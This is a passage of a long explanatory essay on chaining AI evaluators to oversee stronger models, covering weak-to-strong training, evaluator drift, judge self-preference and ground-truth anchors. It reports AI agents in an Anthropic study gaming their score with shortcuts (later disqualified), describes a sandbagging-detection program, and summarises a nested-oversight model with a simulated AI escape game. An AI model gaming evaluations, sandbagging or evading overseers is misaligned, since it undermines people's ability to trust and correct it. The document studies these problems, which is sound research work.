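The team tested the idea on 19 datasets, using a language model with half a billion parameters to teach one with 8 billion. They varied the estimated share of overlapping items in the training data from 0 to 100%, and the student generally did better as the share rose. It could do worse than its teacher when there were too few overlapping items, and it sometimes came close to a strong model trained on correct labels when there were many.

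*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Song and Yun, 2025) gives a numerical example. In its simulation, 40% of items have only easy clues, 30% have only hard clues and 30% have both. The weak model does well when there is an easy clue and otherwise guesses, so it should score about 70 + 15 = 85%, and it scored 85.1%. A student trained on 75 of the weak model's labels did about as well as the weak model, and one trained on 2,000 did better. With 20,000 labels, the student became almost perfect early in training, but then got worse as it fit the weak model's mistakes.

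Oh and colleagues also prove how much data the student needs when data is scarce. With everything else fixed, the number of training items times the square of the overlap share must exceed a threshold, so halving the overlap quadruples the number of items needed. Below a similar threshold, the student still gets at least 12% of the hard-only items wrong. The proof also assumes that overlapping items greatly outnumber hard-only ones, which is optimistic for a chain meant to judge work that people can't.

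Shin and colleagues estimate the overlap without any correct labels. They treat items on which the weak model has low confidence as hard-only, then look for similar items on which it is confident. The method depends on the weak model being unsure when it lacks a usable clue. If the model is overconfident, the method would put hard items in the wrong group.

Overlap helps in training A but makes testing it harder, because A can judge an overlapping item correctly from the easy clue alone. Testing whether A can use the hard clue requires hiding the easy one without changing the correct verdict. In a film review, this could mean deleting "incredible". For proofs, the mathematician could mark a version with every step written out, while A marks a compressed version of the same argument. If A does much worse on the compressed versions, it was relying on the details that made the proofs easy for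 the mathematician.

### From labeled items to unlabeled ones

Lang and colleagues give conditions under which labels on one set of items limit a student's error on another set. They use "covered" for items the teacher labels and "uncovered" for the rest. In our example, the covered items are the proofs the mathematician can mark.

The result depends on which items count as neighbours. For reviews, two texts are neighbours if one is a paraphrase of the other. The theorem then needs two conditions:

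- **Robustness:** the student gives an item the same verdict as its neighbours, at least in most cases.
- **Expansion:** if the student's mistakes make up a share p of the uncovered items, the neighbours of those mistakes make up more than c × p of the covered ones. The number c measures how well the two sets connect.

Suppose the teacher's labels are all correct, the student is perfectly robust and c is 0.5. If the student were wrong on 10% of uncovered items, it would also have to be wrong on their neighbours, which are more than 5% of the covered items. So if it disagrees with only 2% of the covered labels, its error on uncovered items can't exceed 4%. In general,

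error on uncovered items ≤ disagreement on covered items / c

The limit is 20% when c is 0.1, and there is no limit when c is zero. The full theorem also allows for mistakes by the teacher and some lack of robustness. It exempts groups of uncovered items below a chosen size, so the limit can't go below that size.

This theorem is a version of the transfer assumption with an explicit margin, and it explains why some students transfer and others don't. A student that only counts words could learn the "incredible" and "horrible" rule and nothing else. It would match every label the rule gives but have to guess on every review the rule doesn't cover. The theorem excludes this student because it isn't robust, since replacing "incredible" with "superb" changes its prediction.

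Lang and colleagues also trained a student that used a language model's representation of each review. It didn't agree perfectly with the teacher, but it did much better than guessing on uncovered reviews. For positive uncovered reviews, they estimated a limit of 33% on the student's error, which was 29% in the worst of five runs. For negative ones, the limit was 37% and the error was 16%.

Robustness is the easier condition to check, because the mathematician doesn't need to know the right verdict. She can have someone reword long proofs without changing the argument, and count how often A's verdict changes. She shouldn't rely on A if its verdict changes often, but A could be consistently wrong even if its verdict never changes.

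Expansion is much harder to check. Lang and colleagues could estimate c because they also had correct labels for the uncovered reviews, and a chain lacks those labels. Even then, they couldn't search every possible group of mistakes, so they retrained the student on different samples and used the lowest value they found, though the true value could be lower.

Long proofs may also have no suitable neighbours. For the proof with the misused lemma, someone could copy the lemma and the faulty step onto a single page for the mathematician to mark. She might spot the error there, but that helps only if A gives the same verdict on the one-page version and the full proof. A could easily reject the first and accept the second, because most of the work in checking the full proof is finding the two relevant pages.

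Much of the other theory explains how a student avoids copying its teacher's mistakes. According to *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), these explanations usually rely on the student having some advantage, such as greater capacity, stronger limits on how closely it fits the labels, or training that stops early. The paper also studies a student with none of these advantages, which can't copy its teacher exactly because it is trained on only a limited number of labeled examples.

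Ignoring some of the teacher's errors helps a student, but doesn't provide information missing from the labels. *Trust Functions* (2026) summarises recent work in which students inherit systematic errors unless the structure of the data lets them correct these, and weak labels miss whole aspects of a task that the teacher can't represent. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) shows that if both the student's original training data and the weak labels are biased, training on the weak labels doesn't generally lead to the right answer, however many there are.

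It may not be possible to tell how much this matters from the teacher's measured accuracy. In one example from Li and Cai, the teachers have an average squared error of 5 in two situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The situations differ in whether the teachers' largest errors are of a kind the student can learn.

### Small steps

The mathematician could also calibrate A on proofs only slightly easier than the ones it will mark next. The experiments on question difficulty support this, since transfer weakened as the gap in difficulty grew. The logical problem remains, because A could start to fail on proofs slightly longer than the longest ones she used. But she can now rely on a weaker assumption, that A's error rate doesn't change much over a small increase in difficulty.

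Suppose A is wrong on 1% of two-page proofs, 2% of four-page proofs and 3% of six-page proofs. A reasonable guess for eight-page proofs is about 4%. The same trend gives 10% for 20-page proofs, but that estimate is much less certain because a new kind of error could appear as proofs get longer.

She can practise this prediction where she knows the answers. She would set aside her verdicts on six-page proofs, predict A's error rate on them from the shorter proofs, and then check the prediction against those verdicts. Doing this at several lengths would show how large the margin d has been so far. But she can test only a few steps, and they aren't a random sample of all steps because they are all at the easy end. Even if they were a random sample, five good predictions in a row would be compatible with failure at up to 45% of all steps.

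*A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) analyses training that moves from easy to hard questions in small steps. A model attempts questions, an outside checker keeps the correct answers, and the model trains on those. A model that solves 60% of 1,000 questions at the next level gets 600 examples to learn from, but it would get only 50 at a level where it solves 5%. A better model therefore gets more training data, which can make it better still, up to a ceiling.

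They find that raising the difficulty in stages gives a better guarantee than training on a fixed mixture of levels if the model starts out good enough, each stage has enough questions, and neighbouring levels differ moderately in difficulty. So the smallest possible step isn't necessarily the best one for training.

This theory supports a chain only by analogy, because it assumes a reliable checker at every level, and a chain is needed because some levels lack one. It also assumes that every version of the model finds the levels hard in the same order. That is plausible for successive versions of one model, but much less plausible for a mathematician and A, since people and models find different things hard.

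A step also has to be small in every way that matters, not only in length. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* showed poor transfer between forms. An eight-page proof that relies on diagrams could be further from a six-page algebraic proof than a 12-page algebraic one is. The mathematician can look for such differences before she trusts A with the longer proofs, but she will find only the ones she thinks of. Smaller steps also mean more links between her and the longest proofs, and each link has its own unknown margin.

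## Passing trust along several evaluators

Suppose the chain continues past model B to C, D and E, each stronger than the one before. Counting the mathematician, that makes six evaluators and five links. In a pure chain, she tests A and then drops out, and each later model is tested only against its predecessor. In an anchored chain, she also gives every later model her short proofs and compares its verdicts with her own.

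Anchoring takes little effort, because she can reuse the proofs she has already marked as long as the models haven't trained on them. It shows whether the models' verdicts are drifting from hers. But it can't stop the proofs she can judge from becoming a smaller and smaller share of the work.

### How small disagreements add up

Suppose each evaluator disagrees with the next on 2% of the short proofs. If the mathematician and E disagree about a proof, the verdict must change somewhere along the chain. Among 100 proofs, the verdict changes twice at each of the five links, or ten times in total, so she and E can disagree on at most 10%.

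If the changes are independent, a few proofs change twice and end up back at her verdict. With a disagreement rate of p at each of n links, the expected disagreement between the first and last evaluators is

(1 − (1 − 2p)ⁿ) / 2

This comes to 9.2% for five links and 28% for 20.

The full 10% is a realistic possibility, because the models could all drift the same way. If each is slightly more lenient than the last, verdicts change only from "wrong" to "correct". If the mathematician rejected half of the short proofs, E would accept a fifth of the ones she rejected, even with 98% agreement at every link. Nobody would notice this in a pure chain, but in an anchored chain she would find about 30 disagreements in 300 proofs.

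None of this limits E's errors on longer proofs. For that, the transfer assumption has to hold at every link. If the margin d is the same each time, then

last evaluator's error ≤ first evaluator's error + n × (p + d)

If the mathematician is wrong on 1% of short proofs, with p at 2% and d at 1%, E could be wrong on up to 16% of the proofs it judges. If d is 5%, the limit is 36%. These are worst cases, and many of the errors might cancel. But she can only measure p, and has to guess d at every link.

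### The shrinking share people can check

Suppose each evaluator can reliably judge 80% of the proofs that its successor can. The mathematician can then reliably judge 80% of the proofs that A can, 64% of those that B can and about 33% (0.8⁵) of those that E can. The table groups the proofs that E can judge by the weakest evaluator that can judge each one.

| Weakest evaluator able to judge | Share of E's range |
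|---|---|
| Mathematician | 33% |
| A | 8% |
| B | 10% |
| C | 13% |
| D | 16% |
| E | 20% |

In the anchored chain, the mathematician tests E directly on a third of its range. For the next 47% she relies on other models, and for the last 20% nobody has tested E.

She could improve on this by having A, B and C test E as well, each on the proofs it can judge. On the 8% that A can judge but she can't, E would then be one link away from A instead of four. Testing every evaluator against every earlier one takes 15 comparisons instead of five. That seems well worth it, since most need only computer time.

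The coverage figures also weaken the 10% limit on drift. In a pure chain, D and E would normally be compared on everything D can judge, and only 41% of that is short proofs. If all of their 2% disagreement fell on the short proofs, they would disagree on almost 5% of those. Adding up the same worst case for each link gives a limit of 16% instead of 10%. Disagreements are more likely to fall on the harder proofs, but a pure chain offers no way to check this.

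Smaller steps leave less of E's range untested but make the chain longer. If each evaluator could judge 90% of its successor's range, the untested share would fall from 20% to 10%, and the chain would need about eleven links to get as far.

### When more steps help

The formula for E's error suggests that splitting a step is worthwhile only if the margin d shrinks faster than the step. If a step half as large has half the margin, two small steps have the same total margin as one large one, and the extra link adds another 2% of disagreement.

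Engels studies a similar trade-off in the model of nested oversight. Each link is a game between an overseer and a stronger AI that is trying to get something past it. Both have Elo ratings, the system used in chess, and the overseer's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^((AI's rating − overseer's rating)/400))

A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. The overseer has to win at every link, so the chain's chance of success is the product of the chances at each link.

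For example, suppose the final AI is 1,000 points more capable than the first overseer, and an overseer has a 600-point advantage over an equally capable AI because overseeing is easier than evading. The first overseer would be 400 points behind if it oversaw the final AI directly, but if the gap were split into five steps of 200 points, each overseer would be 400 points ahead of the AI it oversees.

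| Steps | Chance of success at each step | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 64% | 41% |
| 5 | 91% | 62% |
| 20 | 96% | 44% |

Splitting the gap helps a great deal at first, but beyond about six steps the extra chances to fail outweigh the benefit.

If evading is easier than overseeing, splitting the capability gap into steps makes oversight less likely to succeed. Suppose the AI has a 100-point advantage over an equally capable overseer, and the total gap is 400 points. Oversight in a single step succeeds 5% of the time. With two steps of 200 points, each succeeds 15% of the time, so both succeed only about 2% of the time.

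Engels fitted the model to four games played by language models: the party game Mafia, debate, finding a flaw hidden in code, and a simulated AI escape. With a 400-point gap and the best number of steps, estimated success ranged from 9.4% for the escape game to 51.7% for debate. The debate figure is only slightly above the 50% a judge would get by guessing.

The models played only single-step games, so the figures for longer chains were calculated rather than observed. The calculations assume that each link succeeds or fails independently, which is doubtful if neighbouring evaluators share errors. They also treat every failure as total, though an evaluator of proofs can be slightly wrong and still be useful. Even without these simplifications, adding links probably helps when each smaller step is much safer than a large one and hurts when it is only a little safer.

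### Chains of teachers and students

The main experiments on longer chains test this only indirectly, because they chain teachers and students. A small model labels examples for a larger one, which labels examples for a still larger one, and so on. These experiments show whether skill is preserved along the chain, but not whether an error rate estimated at one end still holds at the other.

Burns and colleagues tested a chain of models on chess puzzles, with two intermediate sizes between the first teacher and the largest model. They measured the share of the performance gap that the student recovered, which is 0% if it only matches its weak teacher and 100% if it matches a copy of itself trained on correct labels. Students recovered over 40% when the teacher was only slightly smaller and almost nothing when it was tiny, so several small steps worked better than one large one. With the chain,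 accuracy kept rising as the students got larger, whereas it levelled off when the weak teacher trained them directly.

In preliminary experiments, the intermediate models helped only slightly on ordinary language tasks and didn't help at all for reward models. Burns and colleagues think this is because the share recovered on those tasks stayed about the same or rose as the gap grew. They conclude that simple bootstrapping won't be enough to align models much smarter than their supervisors.

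That explanation may be incomplete. Suppose a student always recovers 10% of the gap, roughly the figure for reward models. The first teacher scores 55%, and the next three models would score 60%, 65% and 70% if trained on correct labels. The largest model would then score 56.5% if trained directly on the first teacher's labels and 57.8% if trained through the chain, so the chain should still help a little. Perhaps the difference was too small to notice, or perhaps a teacher that learned from weak labels passes on less than its score suggests.

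#### Filtering what each teacher passes on

*Trust Functions* describes a more successful chain, also in chess, in which each student trains only on the answers its teacher probably got right. To identify these answers, the researchers give the teacher puzzles with known solutions and train a small network to predict, from the teacher's internal activity as it finishes each answer, whether that answer is correct. The network then scores the teacher's answers to new puzzles, and the student trains on the 50,000 highest-scoring answers.

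The first teacher, Qwen3-0.6B, solved only 7% of the test puzzles, but about 95% of the answers the filter kept were correct. The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved by the final student, Qwen3-14B, after training on answers from different sources.

| Source of answers | Unfiltered | Filtered |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B model directly | 38.1 | 44.1 |
| 8B model directly | – | 46.1 |
| Chain from 0.6B | 39.1 | 48.2 |
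| Correct solutions | 40.0 | – |

The chain improved on direct training by one percentage point without the filter. With the filter, it improved on the smallest teacher by about four points and on the 8B teacher by two.

Filtered answers beat correct solutions mostly because the filter changed which puzzles the student trained on. Both training sets had the same number of puzzles. When the researchers kept the filtered puzzles but replaced the teacher's moves with the official solutions, the student taught directly by the 0.6B model scored 43.6%, almost the same as before.

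The filter needs correct answers. It did best with 50,000 labeled puzzles, when it ranked a right answer above a wrong one 96% of the time. With 1,000 puzzles the figure was 84%, which is still usable, and with 100 it was 76%. Each new teacher also needs a new filter, because the filter depends on that teacher's internal activity. So a chain of evaluators built this way needs ground truth at every link as an anchor.

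The researchers also tested a case closer to the mathematician's problem, though with only one link. They trained the filter on standard competition mathematics and used it on harder olympiad problems. It still ranked right answers above wrong ones about 83% of the time with the smallest teacher, but only 69% of the answers it kept were correct. Students trained on the filtered answers improved about 90% as much as they would have with correct answers, so the labels were good enough for training, though too unreliable for testing the next evaluator.

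The filter hardly worked when it was trained on one kind of task and used on another. One trained on chess and used on general-knowledge questions ranked answers correctly 56% of the time, barely better than guessing. *Trust Functions* also acknowledges that the method can't be used where there is no ground truth at all.

#### When the intermediate teachers don't help

Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Scaling properties of same-family on-policy distillation* that chains did slightly worse than direct teaching. They used reinforcement learning with correct answers to train a half-billion-parameter model on school and competition mathematics. That model taught a larger one, which then taught an even larger one.

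The teaching method is called on-policy distillation. The student writes its own solution, and the teacher scores each token (a word or part of a word) by how likely the teacher would have been to write it. Training then makes the student's choices more like the teacher's. Because the student learns from its own attempts rather than by copying finished solutions, a strong student can keep much of its own way of working.

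The table gives each student's best accuracy on the test problems.

| Student | Taught directly by the 0.5B model | End of a chain |
|---|---|---|
| 3B | 61.4% | 60.4% |
| 7B | 72.7% | 70.0–71.3% |
| 14B | 77.7% | 76.8% |

The 14B model had scored about 73% before being taught, so the small teacher added roughly five points and the chain roughly four. Bao and colleagues ran each configuration only once, and with 6,300 test problems, a one-point gap could easily be noise. But all five chains ended below direct teaching, longer ones tended to do slightly worse, and a variant of the method showed the same pattern. The chains shared some of their early stages, so they are somewhat weaker evidence than five independent chains would be.

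The most interesting result is that a higher-scoring model was not always a better teacher. After learning from the 0.5B model, the 1.5B model scored 53.0%, compared with its teacher's 39.8%, but it was a slightly worse teacher for the 3B model than the 0.5B model was. In another comparison, a 3B teacher that had stopped training early scored 66.0%, while a fully trained 1.5B teacher scored 63.6%. The 7B student reached 73.8% with the 3B teacher and 77.5% with the 1.5B teacher.

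Bao and colleagues suggest that a higher-scoring model is a better teacher only if it has something new to teach the student. The 1.5B model's higher score came partly from knowledge that the 3B model already had. The 3B model lacked what the smallest model had gained from reinforcement learning, and each extra stage may lose some of that gain. If evaluators behave similarly, accuracy on an anchor set would be a poor way to choose which evaluator should train the next.

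#### Why the results differ

The three sets of results are fairly consistent with the idea that an intermediate model helps only when it does something the direct step can't. In Burns and colleagues' chess experiments, direct teaching broke down over large gaps, which left a problem that smaller steps could fix. In the mathematics experiments, the smallest model could already teach the largest, and extra stages added more copying but no new information. The filtered chess chain did add new information, because known solutions determined what passed each filter.

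The experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure. The chess task was to produce one move from a position, and the untrained Qwen models scored zero on it, whereas the mathematics students were already competent before training. One method supplied finished answers, and the other scored every token. A useful experiment would run filtered and unfiltered chains on the same mathematics problems, with and without new correct answers at each link.

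These results give the mathematician a reason to skip unnecessary links. If she can test C directly and it does well, basing her trust in C on A and B adds nothing. She should lengthen the chain only where a direct test is impossible or has failed.

### More checks on the same work

Several evaluators can also check the same item. Shao and colleagues did this with a single model. On the hardest competition problems, DeepSeek's system kept revising a proof until 64 separate attempts to find a flaw had failed, or until it ran out of rounds. Repetition helps because the verifier often misses a flaw on one attempt and catches it on another.

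*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) models why repeated checks stop helping. Suppose a verifier accepts 20% of wrong proofs. If each check were independent, only 0.8% of wrong proofs would pass three checks. But the chance of acceptance varies from proof to proof. If 5% of wrong proofs contain a flaw the verifier never detects, and it accepts about 16% of the rest, the overall rate is still 20%. In that case, 5.4% pass three checks, and more checks can never bring the figure below 5%. Using different verifiers that miss the same flaws gives the same result.

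The extra evaluators can also check one another's reasoning. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, had people answer 64 school mathematics questions. Other people saw two of the answers and gave their own verdict, others saw two of those verdicts with the reasons, and so on. Accuracy rose from 66% to 83%, then 91% and 94%. Some of that gain comes from the extra work at each level, but a majority vote among first answers reached only 86% with about the same total effort.

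The results were less encouraging when AI models supplied everything except the final verdict. On harder mathematics questions, people working alone got 44% right. They got 69% right after seeing two answers from Qwen2.5-72B, 70% after also seeing its critiques, and 66% after seeing its critiques of the critiques, barely better than the AI's own 64%. Wen and colleagues didn't test many questions, so the drop may be due to chance, but there is no sign that the critiques of the critiques helped. A person who gives the final verdict after a long series of AI judgements may mostly repeat them.

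### New ground truth along the way

The best way to shorten a chain of evaluators is to find ground truth partway along it. Yin (2026), in *Grading the Graders*, argues that a check can serve as an anchor only if its errors are unrelated to those of the system it checks. A physical measurement or the result of running a program qualifies, but another language model's answer doesn't, because it may be wrong for the same reasons.

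For mathematics, the obvious candidate is a proof checker such as Lean. Suppose a model translates an 80-page proof into Lean's formal language. Lean checks every step, and it would catch the misused lemma because it requires proof that the lemma's conditions hold each time it is used. The mathematician no longer has to follow all 80 pages, but she still has to check that the formal statement matches the theorem because, as Yin points out, the checker certifies only the proof. If the theorem is about all whole numbers and the translation covers only even ones, Lean will still accept a valid proof of the translated statement.

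Definitions in advanced mathematics can be long, but checking one statement may still be easy enough for her to do reliably. If so, she has ground truth for some long proofs and can test E on them directly. She can also start the formula for E's error from C, adding two links instead of five, if mechanical checks establish C's error rate on the proofs it judges.

Lean is better at confirming correct proofs than at identifying wrong ones, because a failed translation may be the translator's fault. To test whether E catches errors, she would still need wrong proofs, perhaps made by planting errors in the checked ones. The formalised proofs also aren't a random sample. They may be tidier than most, or come from fields with more complete formal libraries. She would then be assuming transfer from formalised proofs to unformalised ones instead of from short proofs to long ones, and the gap may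 be smaller.

Running code provides similar anchors for programming. If a program fails a reasonable test, it is wrong whatever an evaluator thinks of it, but a program may pass every test and still fail on an input nobody tried. Yin describes the same weakness in checks on equations, where substituting 2 into x² = 4 confirms that 2 is a solution but doesn't reveal that −2 was missed.

Answers to questions about an AI system's behaviour can rarely be checked automatically, the way a proof checker checks a proof. *Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) describes a plan by the research organisation Transluce to make such checks possible by turning the questions into programs. Each program runs an experiment on the model under study, for instance by changing its prompt or internal activity and measuring what it does. Transluce would train an overseer to predict the results of a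 huge number of these programs. The training answers come from running the programs, so they don't depend on what people can judge.

One example program tests for sandbagging. It generates 20 tasks of a given type and runs the model on each task with and without a label identifying it as a safety evaluation. Another AI model rates the skill of every answer from 0 to 10. The program reports sandbagging if the unlabeled answers score more than 1.5 points higher on average. The overseer looks for task types where this happens, and a person can then rerun the program to check the overseer's claim.

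Steinhardt writes that such training data "can never be wrong". This is true of the program's output, but that output doesn't always answer the original question. In the sandbagging example, the scores come from an AI judge, so the program establishes only that the judge saw a difference in skill. A judge that can't understand the answers would still give scores. By Yin's standard, the anchor is sound only where the program measures something directly, such as whether code runs or which option the model picks.

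The plan splits the hard question of whether the overseer's claim about a model is right into two that may be easier: whether the program gives the claimed result, and whether it measures the right thing. Rerunning the program answers the first. To answer the second, someone still has to read the code and, if the program calls an AI judge, test that judge too. As of July 2026, this was a research plan, with no results yet showing how far an overseer trained this way could be trusted.

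## Where the transfer has failed without deception

An evaluator that isn't trying to deceive can still agree with trusted verdicts on easy items and be wrong on hard ones. It may have learned to detect something other than correctness, or it may share its mistakes with whoever checks it. A training method that works on one task may fail on another. In some kinds of work, the trusted verdicts are consistently wrong.

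### Features that stand out more than truth

Most tests of easy-to-hard generalization use datasets in which every question has a definite answer, right and wrong answers are about equally common, and whether an answer is correct stands out to the model more than anything else about it. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* introduces datasets that each lack one of these properties. Its easy-to-hard method was a linear probe trained on simple labeled statements about which of two numbers is larger, which it compared with methods that use no correct labels, such as contrast consistent search. No method reliably did well on these datasets.

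One dataset paired a right and a wrong solution to each of its school arithmetic problems. The prompt added that a professor favoured the answer in one of the solutions, which the researchers had picked at random. This uninformative opinion lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. Adding stray exclamation and question marks to one solution changed most methods' accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing its tense did so by less than 2. The researchers think that agreement with an authority is more prominent inside the model than punctuation or tense, so a probe is more likely to classify by it instead of by truth.

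Another dataset contained political statements labeled for factual accuracy and political leaning, and the two labels were unrelated. When the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, nearly every method gave labels that matched political leaning better than accuracy. Only some probes that combined many simpler probes avoided this. Number comparisons have no political leaning, so good results on them could not have revealed the problem.

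The mathematician can test for features she suspects of influencing model A. She could attach a famous professor's endorsement to a random half of the short proofs and see whether model A accepts those more often. She can't do this for a feature that appears only in long proofs.

Easy-to-hard training did better when bad examples were rare. The researchers used sequences of ten computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran malware. Methods trained on these sequences struggled when at least 99% of them were safe. The number-comparison probe wasn't trained on them. With Llama 3.1 70B, it ranked a malicious sequence as more suspicious than a safe one 87% of the time, while no other method exceeded 75%. That is surprisingly good, given that comparing numbers has little to do with malware. With the 8B version, the probe managed only 67%.

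The last dataset mixed arithmetic solutions with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good evaluator should give extreme scores to the arithmetic and middling scores to the opinions. The researchers measured this with

relative confidence = ½ × variance of arithmetic scores / variance of all scores

The measure is close to 100% if every opinion gets about the same middling score, and 50% if scores for the two kinds of item are distributed identically. It was below 60% for every easy-to-hard and unsupervised method, including some that ranked arithmetic solutions well. If the two kinds of item had the same average score, 60% would mean that the arithmetic scores had only 1.5 times the variance of the opinion scores. An evaluator like this is poorly suited to a system that relies on verdicts only when the evaluator is confident. However, the measure slightly understates how well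 a method does, because it is also lower when the two kinds of item have different average scores.

The researchers hoped that combining methods would help, because the easy labels might rule out irrelevant features such as political leaning, while the unlabeled hard items would show which features matter on the hard task. They trained some probes on both kinds of data at once. They also combined up to 256 probes, weighting each by how well it agreed with the others or how well it did on easy items. These combinations sometimes did better, but none did so reliably.

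The experiments may understate what easy training can do. The models had to answer without reasoning first, and the researchers didn't test fine-tuning. They also read the probes from the layer where contrast-consistent search worked best on ordinary arithmetic, and Mallen and colleagues had found that the choice of layer can make a large difference.

### Evaluators that make the same mistakes

Shared mistakes make a stronger evaluator look more accurate than it is. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measured how similar language models' mistakes are.

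Simply counting how often two models are both right or both wrong would be misleading, because accurate models match often anyway. If two models are each right on 90% of questions and their errors are independent, they will match on 82%. An older measure, error consistency, counts only the agreement beyond this:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two models actually match on 91% of questions, their similarity is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. A similarity of 0 means they match no more often than independent models would, and 1 means they always match.

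Goel and colleagues made two changes and called the result CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement). First, two models that choose different wrong answers to a multiple-choice question no longer count as agreeing. Second, CAPA uses the probability a model gives each option, so a model that is 51% sure of an answer is treated as almost the same as one that is 49% sure. Calculating chance agreement requires knowing the correct answers, so the mathematician could calculate CAPA for short proofs but not for long ones.

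The team then had nine judges mark 39 models' answers to difficult exam questions without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its much smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. On a multiple-choice version of the same questions, Llama scored higher than the small Qwen model, 51% to 41%.

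Part of that correlation arises because a more accurate model deserves higher marks and also tends to resemble a good judge. After controlling for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. Goel and colleagues acknowledge this doesn't show that similarity causes the higher marks. But a judge without an answer key will presumably tend to accept the answer it would have given. If so, a judge from a different company helps only if it makes different mistakes.

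Similarity between models also seems to limit how much one can teach another. Across 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, strong students gained less from weak teachers whose mistakes were like their own. The teacher got some items right that a copy of the student trained on correct labels got wrong. After learning from the teacher, the student got 42% of these items right. Weak-to-strong training can therefore teach the student new things as well as elicit what it already knows.

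The team also sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Wrong answer keys could explain some of this. When the key is wrong, good models may agree on the true answer and all be marked wrong, and such cases make up a larger share of recorded mistakes as models improve. The models also date from early 2025 or before, so the trend may have changed since. If it has continued, agreement between evaluators is the weakest evidence of correctness at the far end of a chain, where the evaluators are most capable and nobody else can check them.

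### Judges that favour their own work

In a chain, B may be the strongest model available, so developers might use it both to write long proofs and to mark them. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, studied what happens when models judge their own programs. Each judge had to say whether a program would pass a test, and running the program gave the correct verdict. The researchers then calculated

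self-preference ratio = share of its own failures that a judge passes / share of unrelated models' failures that it passes

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. The table gives results for six of the 12 judges.

| Judge | Accuracy | Self-preference ratio |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97% | 20.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95% | 1.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 92% | 1.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 91% | 6.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77% | 1.0 |
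| Qwen3 4B | 67% | 2.2 |

GPT-5 was the most accurate judge and had by far the highest ratio. The ratio could be high even if GPT-5 didn't recognise and favour its own work. A model that misread a problem when writing a program may misread it in the same way when judging the program. GPT-5 also probably failed mostly on hard problems, where judging is harder too. Pombal and colleagues controlled for difficulty and report that judges still favour their own work, but the ratio isn't adjusted for difficulty.

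Overall accuracy can hide this bias. Suppose B accepts 1% of other models' wrong proofs but 20% of its own. If B wrote 5% of the wrong proofs in the anchor set, it will accept about 2% of the wrong proofs overall. If developers then use B to mark only its own long proofs, it will accept 20% of the wrong ones, ten times the rate on the anchor set.

The bias was weaker when the judges checked simple instructions, such as avoiding commas. Eleven of the 12 ratios were above 1, but only two were statistically significant.

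Medical questions often have no answer key. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors, then had each model rank all eight answers. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other judges ranked it. All eight models favoured their own answers, including those whose answers ranked near the bottom. The bias persisted when the judges had no marking criteria. Hiding which model wrote each answer did not remove the bias, and revealing it reduced the bias by only 0.09 places.

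A judge may prefer its own answers because it is biased or because they are better, and *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites earlier work showing that naive comparisons mix the two explanations. Comparing how different judges rank the same answer avoids this common problem. But Ansari and colleagues had no ground truth, so they couldn't tell whether the judge or the rest of the panel was closer to the correct ranking.

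A panel of judges helps somewhat. Pombal and colleagues took a majority vote of five judges from different model families. The panel's verdicts were at least as accurate as each judge's own and less biased, but some bias remained. The quality of the judges mattered more than the variety of families. If the best models' mistakes are becoming more alike, panels will help less in future.

### A method that worked on chat but struggled with code

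*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic test of whether nine AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 could find better ways to train a strong model on a weak model's labels. The weak model had half a billion parameters and the strong model had 4 billion. The strong model had to learn which of two chat answers was better.

Two human researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and recovered 23% of the performance gap (a PGR of 0.23). The agents reached a PGR of 0.97 after five more days, at a cost of about $18,000. The student then performed almost as well as if it had learned from correct labels.

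Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) next applied two of the agents' best methods to judging mathematics and code. The researchers could adjust the settings but not the methods themselves. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, and the code score was still twice the human baseline. The second method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the results worse on code. It relied heavily on the student's own predictions before training, which were much less accurate for code. One would expect this if the method mainly elicits knowledge the student already has.

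A trial on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system improved the score by half a point, which was within the noise. According to the technical account by Wen and colleagues, the trial used a method with a PGR of 0.78, although Anthropic describes it as a test of the agents' most effective method, which had a PGR of 0.97. The result is therefore not evidence of how well the 0.97 method would work in production. The method identified by Wen and colleagues estimates which of the teacher's labels are wrong, partly from the strong model's initial preferences. On the production data, those preferences were too weak to correct many labels. The team had tried only the simplest way of asking the model for its preferences, and suspects that a better one would help.

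The agents also found ways to score well without learning anything from the teacher. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, and told the student to choose it. On the coding task, agents grouped solutions by the model that had probably written them and worked out which groups contained more correct ones. Anthropic disqualified the cheating entries it found.

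Some of these shortcuts also worked on test data chosen to differ from the training data. For code, the training problems ranged from easy to medium, and the test problems from medium-hard to very hard. A quirk shared by easy and hard items could likewise mislead the mathematician when she practises predicting A's accuracy on longer proofs. Anthropic suggests letting agents test their ideas on several kinds of task during development, then checking the results on entirely new datasets.

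### When the trusted verdicts are wrong

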